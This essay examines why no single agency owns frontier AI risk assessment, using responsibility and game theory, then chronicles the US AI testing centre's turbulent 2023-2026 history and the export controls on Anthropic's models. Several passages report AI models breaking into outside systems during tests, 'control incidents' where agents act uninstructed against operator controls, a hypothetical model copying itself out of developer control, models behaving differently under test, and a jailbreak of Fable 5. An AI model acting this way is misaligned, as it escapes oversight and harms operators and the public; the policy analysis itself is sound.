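# What happens to AI risk assessment when no agency owns it

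## What it means for an agency to own AI risk assessment

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. A handful of companies build frontier models, and governments want to know how dangerous they are. In most countries, no single public body is responsible for assessing that danger. Ministries, sector regulators, intelligence agencies and emergency offices each do part of the work. Since 2023, several governments have added safety institutes, which test frontier models but usually have no power to regulate them.

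A risk assessment has four steps. Assessors first work out how a model could cause serious harm. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the possibilities into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks), malfunctions, and systemic risks such as labour disruption or the concentration of power. Then the assessors test the model. If they worry that it could help an amateur break into a power company's network, they might build a replica of the network and see how far an amateur gets with and without the model. Next they judge how likely and how severe the harm would be outside the laboratory. This is hard because current models have uneven abilities. They do well on difficult scientific problems but still fail at some kinds of counting. Finally, the assessors report the result to someone who can act on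 it.

The agency also has to repeat its assessments. Developers can now improve a model substantially by training it further after the main run and by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a finding can become outdated even if the model's name hasn't changed. The International AI Safety Report describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in weak rules and one that waits for proof leaves people exposed to the risks.

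### The five elements of ownership

To own AI risk assessment, an agency needs a mandate, access to the models, staff and money, a duty to report, and someone obliged to respond to its findings. Older fields of government show what happens when one of these is missing.

A mandate is a legal instruction to do the task. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) recounts that five US federal agencies supervised finance sector by sector until the reforms of 2010, and that critics found certain nonbank financial institutions escaped regulation altogether. None of the five agencies had the job of watching the whole financial system. It also matters who gives the instruction. An agency has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it and sets its duties, so that a minister or president cannot end them alone.

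Access means being able to examine the model itself, including unreleased versions. An agency that can use only the released product tests it with the safeguards on. It may report that the model refuses to help with a weapon, but never learn what the model can do once someone removes the safeguards. Xavier notes that the international report repeatedly discusses this imbalance of information between developers and everyone else.

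Capacity means staff and money. The International Health Regulations bind states to detect outbreaks and report them quickly, but *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that states' ability to do so still lags behind their formal promises. A health ministry without laboratories can breach its duty without knowing it.

The last two elements are a duty to report findings and a duty to respond to them. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that US agencies had failed to share information or pool their analysis, so relevant knowledge did not reach the people who could have combined it. A duty to report exists to make agencies pass that knowledge on. Congress had created the commission, but many of its recommendations were ignored and others watered down, according to the political theorist Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility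 for Failures of Government*. If nobody has to respond to an assessor's findings, even a sound assessment can have no effect.

A responsibility gap is an assessment task that no public body is both required and able to carry out. For example, there is a gap when a safety institute has excellent testers but no duty to test, or when a ministry has the duty but no testers.

### How gaps arise and why they last

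Four bodies of theory explain such gaps, and they point to different culprits.

Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two conditions that the phrase covers. In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, each person is responsible for a different feature of the outcome. AI assessment in most countries looks like fragmented responsibility. One body is responsible for cyber defence and another for medical devices, and a danger that involves both fields may be assigned to neither body.

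For AI, the theory predicts that every agency will be able to show after a disaster that its own piece was in order, and that officials who expect this will have little reason to look hard for risks beforehand. Thompson criticises the September 11 commission for settling on impersonal causes, above all a "failure of imagination", which did not identify any post to redesign. He proposes naming particular people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure, with a duty to monitor it and correct its defects. He concedes the irony that this adds still more hands, though with better defined duties.

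In a 2003 article on what he called the regulatory commons, the law professor William Buzbee argued that regulators have an incentive to neglect problems that none of them owns. He adapted the idea from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture. When a harm such as urban sprawl fits no regulator's territory, but many regulators could each act on part of it, the first to act bears the full burden and shares the credit. Frontier AI fits this description closely, since the same model is used in banking, medicine and schools. The theory predicts that agencies will produce plenty of statements and working groups, but few will spend their own budgets on testing.

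*Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) examines how legislatures assign authority to agencies. A statute can give a field to one agency or to several, and it can cover all or part of that field. Overlap occurs when two agencies have authority over the same part of a field. Underlap, which scholars have studied far less, occurs when no agency has authority over a part. A vague statute can produce either, since it might empower both agencies or neither. A legislature may leave the boundary vague on purpose, hoping that rival agencies will build up expertise in order to claim authority. For AI, this predicts that several agencies will claim the prestigious parts of the work, as in the 2026 US dispute over which agency should test models, while none will claim the parts likely to bring only trouble.

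The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies leave some work unclaimed because they want to protect their autonomy and avoid tasks that fit poorly with their core mission or would make them enemies. Gersen cites him to dispute the common belief that every agency wants to grow, and gives two examples. The US Environmental Protection Agency told the Supreme Court that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco before it reversed its position. On Wilson's account, a medical regulator will assess AI inside medical devices but leave the underlying general-purpose model to someone else. If it were ordered to assess that model too, it would probably treat the work as secondary.

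These theories describe tendencies, and the evidence for them is mixed. Gersen concludes that nobody knows what the typical agency is trying to maximise, though some argue for budgets, autonomy or leisure. How an agency responds to AI testing therefore depends a good deal on whether its officials see it as a source of money and standing or as a liability, and it can be both within one agency.

Once divided, authority tends to stay divided. Freeman and Rossi attribute this to legislative committees that will not give up oversight of "their" agencies, to the agencies themselves, and to the clients who benefit from them. Many of these divisions are unplanned. Successive legislatures add new powers to old ones until no majority would vote for the whole arrangement. Others are compromises. If one chamber trusts a strict agency and the other trusts a business-friendly one, a bill may pass only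 if it gives the task to both. A gap that arose by accident is easier to close than one that was negotiated, because somebody still wants the negotiated one.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published in 1985, models the temptation to wait for someone else to act. *Let George Do It*, a later paper on the same problem, restates its rules. Applied to agencies, the rules are that any of n agencies could assess a new model, and all of them decide at the same moment. An agency that does the assessment loses c, in staff time, money and quarrels with the developer. If at least one agency acts, every agency gains b, which is larger than c. If none acts, none gains anything.

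An agency that acts gets b − c for certain. An agency that waits gets b only if one of the others acts. Call q the chance that any given agency waits. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where all agencies use the same odds and none can do better by changing them, acting and waiting must be equally good:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), and therefore q^(n−1) = c/b.

The chance that all n agencies wait is q^n, which works out as (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the assessment costs a fifth of what it is worth, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are these:

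| Number of agencies | Chance that a given agency acts | Chance that none acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the number of agencies grows, the chance that none of them acts rises towards 20%. Each agency's expected benefit stays at b − c, the same as a lone agency would get by doing the work itself.

The ratio c/b matters as much as the number of agencies. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* shows that a bigger loss from failure, b, makes it more likely that somebody acts. If b doubles while c stays the same, the chance that all ten agencies wait falls from 17% to 8%. A minister who must personally explain a missed danger to parliament has, in effect, a larger b.

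Real agencies differ from the players in the game in ways that can raise or lower the chance that one of them acts. They talk to each other and move in sequence, so an agency can see that nobody has started and step in. Their costs also differ, and an agency that already employs testers with security clearances can act at a much lower cost than the rest. Some agencies want the work for the budget it brings, in which case c is negative and they compete to do it. Even in laboratory versions of the game, played by people, volunteering has not fallen steadily with group size, although the equilibrium predicts that it should. The percentages are an illustration, not a forecast.

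Real agencies also differ from those in the game in ways that make an adequate assessment less likely. In the game, each agency receives the full benefit b, but preventing a disaster mostly benefits the public. An agency whose own share of the benefit is smaller than c will never volunteer, however few other agencies there are. Many agencies also cannot lawfully spend money on a task the legislature has not given them. Finally, the game treats an assessment as either done or not done, but in practice a shallow test by one agency can lead the others not to do their own.

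Besides the symmetric equilibrium, there are n others, one for each agency, in which that agency acts for certain and the rest wait. The agencies cannot tell which equilibrium they are in. A statute that names one agency resolves this uncertainty, provided that agency also has the access and staff to do the work.

### The case for dividing the task

There are good reasons to hesitate before putting the work in one place, even though all of this seems to argue for it. The most obvious is that different agencies have different expertise. Officials who guard nuclear secrets can recognise a dangerous answer about weapon design, while a bank supervisor knows how a failure in the payments system would spread. Freeman and Rossi also describe legislators separating functions deliberately. In US workplace safety, one body writes and enforces the standards and another hears employers' appeals, because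 the same officials should not do both. By the same logic, a government might keep those who test AI models apart from those who promote the industry.

Dividing authority among several agencies can also protect against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, because several agencies are harder to capture than one. This argument has some force in AI, where a few wealthy companies control access to the models and can hire the testers away. But Gersen observes that overlapping authority can also leave outside groups unsure which agency did what, so that they have to monitor all of them.

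The political scientist Martin Landau made the most developed argument for duplication in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought public administration had wrongly learned to regard all such duplication as waste. Drawing on the mathematician John von Neumann, he argued that adding spare parts one at a time multiplies reliability (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022). He also argued that an organisation stripped to the minimum number of parts cannot detect its own errors (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). This second argument bears more directly on assessment, because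 a sole assessor that is wrong has nobody to contradict it.

Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems*, which Farnam Street quotes, uses the example of a car with two independent brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. Similarly, if two assessors each miss 20% of the dangers in an AI model, and their misses are independent, both miss only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). A third such assessor would bring that below 1%.

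The benefit of adding a second assessor depends on whether the two are independent. The risk analysts Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) warn that duplicate components rarely fail independently, since they often face the same loads, and that identical components share any design errors. Suppose two AI assessors each miss 20% of dangers, and half of those misses come from a blind spot in a method they both use. Both will miss that 10% of dangers. Their other misses are independent and coincide for only about 1% of dangers. Together they miss about 11%, nearly three times the 4% that fully independent assessors would miss, and adding more assessors who use the same method cannot bring the figure below 10%.

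Two government testers can easily share blind spots, because they may run the same public benchmarks, hire the same contractor and rely on the same documents from the developer. If the model behaves differently under test than in ordinary use, both will see the same misleading behaviour. A second assessor is worth paying for when it differs from the first in its method, its data or how it gained access to the model.

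People in an agency may work less hard when a second agency has the same job, unlike a brake circuit with a backup. Gersen summarises the work of Michael Ting, who modelled redundant agencies as strategic actors and found that free-riding can leave a legislature worse off with two agencies than with one, particularly when both share its aims. Duplication helps when the agencies' aims are far from the legislature's, and the threat of closure can make rivals compete.

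To combine the two calculations, suppose c is still a fifth of b, each test independently misses 20% of dangers, and each agency chooses whether to test. A test then helps only when all the other agencies have missed the danger and this one catches it. In equilibrium, the chance that all the others miss it is therefore 0.2/0.8, or 25%, and the chance that every agency misses it is 0.25^(n/(n−1)). That is 6% with two agencies, 18% with five and 21% with ten. A single agency required to test would miss 20%, slightly less than ten agencies that can choose. Two agencies required to test would miss 4%. Landau's argument therefore supports requiring several agencies to test, but gives little support for letting them choose.

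### Coordinating a shared task

Freeman and Rossi accept that some agencies should merge, but think legislatures can rarely manage it politically. They dislike the word "redundancy" because it lumps together four situations that need different treatment. Two agencies may have essentially the same function, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in US antitrust law. They may do similar work in neighbouring areas, like the regulators of meat and of other foods. Agencies with quite different missions may have to cooperate on one task, as park managers and border police do along the border. Or a project may need every agency's consent, which gives each one a veto. A rule that several bodies must approve a frontier model before release would belong to this last kind, which typically fails through deadlock. Leaving each regulator to test AI in its own sector resembles the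 food system, where the danger is that no regulator covers the risks that fall between sectors.

The tools for coordinating agencies range roughly from weak to strong, and the weakest lets an agency consult another if it chooses. A statute can make the consultation compulsory, require the agency to answer the other's advice publicly, treat that advice as the default, or require full agreement. Agencies can also sign written agreements or write rules jointly, and the White House can run councils to coordinate them. For AI assessment, the duty to answer publicly looks the most useful, because it supplies the fifth element of ownership without changing any agency's jurisdiction. A regulator that received a safety institute's warning could still reject it, but would have to give reasons.

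Coordination has a poor record when no single agency is responsible for the whole. About fifteen US federal agencies deal with food safety, and by 2010 they had 71 agreements with one another. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the system's oversight inconsistent and its coordination ineffective. Freeman and Rossi look to the president, who has the motive and the means to make agencies work together. That is reasonable, but it makes the arrangement depend on one person's continued interest, and coordination cannot supply testers to agencies that have none.

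Mengesha extends the coordination problem to frontier AI and the companies developing it. Leading developers publish safety policies that tie specified capabilities to specified safeguards. Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses High and Critical thresholds, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha argues that these policies focus on prevention, within one firm and for one type of hazard at a time, and offer little guidance on how firms, regulators and infrastructure operators would coordinate once prevention fails. He gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but does not improve itself. Existing policies contain no explicit trigger for that case, and responders might be discussing it for the first time when it happens.

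He explains the gap much as Buzbee would. Preparedness benefits everyone a little, while its costs fall on whoever slows development or pays for standby staff. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate policy, players who did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was stopped investing in avoiding it, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

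Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a firm that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. Mengesha admits that organisations might file plans they cannot carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence.

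The registry would be inexpensive and would expose some gaps before an emergency does. But it has not been tried, and Mengesha does not say how the first one would get started. Someone would have to choose to run it, and each agency that could do so might reasonably wait for another to volunteer.

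## The US AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

Most frontier AI developers are American, and since 2023 one small US government unit has had the job of testing their models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards and does not regulate. The unit began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

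### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department set up the institute in 2023, after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Within a year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. NIST's list of the centre's work also includes a joint pre-release test with the British safety institute and the first meeting of an international network of such bodies, in San Francisco.

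No law established the institute. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill to create such a centre by law to evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Congress did not pass the bill, so no law required the institute to exist when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration also removed Biden-era rules that required safety reviews of frontier models, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*, so the institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer consented.

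The AI Safety Institute survived the change of government, as MeriTalk noted, though it had no part in the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In May, the administration was planning to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and a draft announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without "safety" in it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) described the renamed centre as the industry's main point of contact in the government. Lutnick told an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to go to ask whether a model was safe, but added that "we're not going to regulate it", as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported.

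In autumn 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* described the order. The centre then got its third name, but it still tests the same kinds of system.

### What the centre does

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current tasks, beginning with guidelines and voluntary standards. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It assesses foreign models, including for hidden "backdoors", and works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on methods. Its last task is to represent US interests against "burdensome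 and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. One office therefore both tests and promotes an industry, a combination legislatures have often tried to avoid elsewhere.

Under a testing agreement, a developer lets the centre examine a model before release, and the centre tells the developer what it found. Foreign models are easier to access when their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then download them and run the model.

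The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. The centre finished its assessment 22 days later and published it on 17 July as NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The centre judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks, and it refused fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. It was better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting attempts to trick it, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

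The centre also helps to build tests. DualChem, a benchmark it developed with the company Scale AI, contains 600 dual-use chemistry questions, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and they usually answered even when they had recognised that a question was dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this.

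Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. Government testers therefore have a measure that public benchmarks cannot provide, though they rely on a contractor for it. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025, and the first benchmark appeared in October 2026, a long wait when a model can be out of date within months.

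In October 2026 the centre also issued guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after several companies disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. Its ten practices start with technical controls and end with sharing information publicly. The seventh is to check containment before an agent resumes work, and the ninth is to notify the government. All ten are voluntary, so the document does not require developers to report incidents.

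### The events of 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon.

On 5 May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre now had agreements with all the leading American developers. A few days later the announcement disappeared from its website. CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White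 House had asked for this because the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign. Officials also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies.

Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It gave the classified testing of models' cyber abilities to other agencies, including the NSA. The following week the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, among them National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. The centre was to keep testing internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounted that some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to do what the centre was already doing. Gold found the same dispute continuing in August. Some officials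 wanted to route testing through the NSA, and others replied that only the centre had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would hinder the work.

The pause drew criticism from Trump's own party. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish again as far as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued mainly that publishing would help the US compete with China. Published findings help American researchers, he said, and the centre's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown businesses which models to avoid. Companies and policy groups also complained about the government's secrecy, according to *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026).

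Fall resigned after a few months. By August Representative Ro Khanna was asking Lutnick why the centre had no permanent director. The head of NIST has since also served as its acting director.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials of the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

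The congressional letters show how unclear the chain of command had become. Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, although Lutnick formally ran the centre. Khanna wrote to Lutnick, who had already invited the other two to share the job.

The centre has published some work since the June instruction, although ABC News also reported that it had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list for that period includes the GLM-5.2 assessment, an entry on its successor GLM-5.3, joint work with the British institute, the October guidance, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The entries since June that name a model concern Chinese models, as did most of the model assessments that the centre published as CAISI before June. An outsider can therefore learn more from the centre about a Chinese model than about an American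 one, even though the American models are more capable and the centre can examine them before release.

### Money and staff

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because some include a loan and others do not.

| Source, 2026 | The US centre | Compared with the British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Roll Call, June | Up to $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026 | No comparison |
| Transformer, July | About $15 million | British funding almost six times as large, with more than three times the staff |
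| Gold, August | Under $15 million; roughly 30 staff | British budget much larger, with three times the staff |
| ABC News, November | $10 million a year | British budget about eight times as large |

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) and ABC News count only the money that Congress appropriates. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government technology projects. The loan is spread over two years, so it adds $5 million to the annual total, bringing it to $15 million.

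The comparisons with Britain then largely agree. Eight times $10 million gives a British budget of $80 million a year, and six times $15 million gives $90 million. Six is the fairer ratio for comparing what the two bodies can spend now, and eight better reflects what the US centre can count on once the loan runs out.

The centre's staff are well regarded despite its small budget. Transformer reported in July that many people considered its technical talent among the strongest in Washington, and named Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety. By August, Gold was describing Christiano as a former adviser to the centre. The centre has a staff of 30, so a few such departures can end a whole line of testing.

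### How far the centre owns the task

The centre has a weak mandate because the executive branch wrote the centre's list of tasks and can rewrite it, as it did in 2025. The June order then gave part of the same field to other agencies.

The centre has access to models only for as long as developers choose to grant it. Five leading companies have agreements with it, and OpenAI has publicly asked the government to strengthen it. This support helps the centre, but relying on it gives the centre a reason to avoid upsetting the companies it tests. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the US centre. The American testers may have found less, or the companies may not have credited them with problems they reported, and the public has no way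 to check.

The centre's capacity is also limited. Its staff of about 30 can assess a few models well, but they cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign models and technical standards, and developers release new models every few months.

The centre fails on the last two elements. Its published task list contains no duty to report findings to Congress or the public, so a few officials could pause its reports with an instruction. Transformer observes that nobody in the government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to it. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026, the centre seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, and Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. Neither appears to have influenced the decision much, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

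By this measure, the United States has a competent testing centre that partly owns AI risk assessment. Its weakest point is the link between findings and decisions, which a larger budget alone would not fix.

### Independence and influence

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House's growing role might politicise decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for putting nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge.

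Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. After the Mythos episode this is a serious argument, because even an independent assessor is of little use if its findings never reach the decision-makers.

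Still, the events of 2026 support the critics. The centre was formally part of the Commerce Department when the White House removed its director, deleted its announcement and paused its reports, so its distance from the president had protected it very little. Moving it closer would sacrifice little independence, but it would put the centre under some of the people who had restricted it. Its leaders would report to two officials, one of whom, Cairncross, had helped impose the pause on publication. The promise of funds is also weaker than it sounds, because Congress decides appropriations. The White House can request more money or find temporary sources, but it cannot give the centre a lasting budget.

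A testing institute can work closely with political leaders and still have its findings made public. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and developers still credit the institute in their documents with finding flaws in their models. The US centre could have both influence and some independence if it advised the president and had a legal right to publish. It currently has no such right, and its influence would depend on whether Cairncross and Kratsios chose to use its work.

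### The AI Security and Innovation Act

A House Science Committee bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law by amending a 2020 law on AI research. It would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The stated purpose in the draft text is American leadership in the "research, development, and evaluation" of AI systems. The 2024 bill used nearly the same sentence but specified the evaluation of robustness, resilience and safety.

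The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Even the full amount would be about a quarter of the implied British budget. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the figure "insufficient". He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million and the other to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed, but he did not want to endanger the bill. According to Transformer, a procedural rule limited the bill to $20 million.

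The bill also orders a study of whether the centre needs more powers and money, and whether it should move from NIST to another Commerce office or become its own agency within the department. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety testing. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. It would also have the centre license independent auditors of frontier models. The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it would override many state AI laws, and its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

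A statute would prevent a president from abolishing the centre by order, and might make it easier to recruit people who want a stable job. Transformer argues that it would protect the centre from political influence and from a hostile administration. The claim about political influence is doubtful. In 2026 the White House changed the centre's leadership and controlled what it published, but never tried to abolish it. A statute would limit those powers only if it addressed them directly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that, if the bill passed, the centre's work would be similar to what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

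The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, a week after its introduction. The legislative record in the American Institute of Physics's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action since. The bill will lapse, as the 2024 bill did, unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

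## The US government's decisions on frontier models in 2026

The US centre can test a model but has no power to keep it off the market. In June 2026 other parts of the government intervened in two releases. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Congress had not told any agency to review models before release, so officials worked out as they went along who would assess the models and who would decide.

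### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they are versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. American and British testers both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank.

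Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because cyberattacks that used it could threaten the financial system. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) noted that he does not oversee AI testing.

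White House officials asked the NSA to help review the problem. The NSA replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On 12 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* named Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, and three White House aides joined some of the calls. Lutnick had phoned Amodei on President Trump's instructions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

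Lutnick's letter arrived just after five that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a government licence before letting any foreign national use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and by ten that evening it had switched both models off for everyone. Axios reported that when Amodei realised the letter would have this effect, he phoned Lutnick, who told him that this was the goal.

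Officials and reporters have given different reasons for the controls. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the administration acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak (Fortune, 2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported a suspicion that an organisation in China had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cited a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. If the Post's report is right, the jailbreak may have triggered the controls without being the main reason for them.

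### The evidence behind the controls

In July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Kessler what the decision was based on. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he replied, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and cited the US centre. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said a letter like Lutnick's does not need their formal approval.

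Kessler named the US centre as the assessor, while press accounts name the NSA. Both agencies may have contributed, since the centre seems to have tested the technology days before the shutdown. But the centre's findings seem unlikely to have supported the controls. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards for Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the researchers thought highly of safeguards that their own department had treated as inadequate. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, and the centre could not easily confirm or correct it because it had been told to pause its public reports.

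The NSA and the centre could both have been right, because they seem to have answered different questions. The NSA judged whether someone could remove the safeguards. Many security experts think this is possible with every current model, so it gives little reason to single out Fable 5. A better basis for a decision is how much a jailbroken Fable 5 would add to what an attacker can already do. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had identified. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

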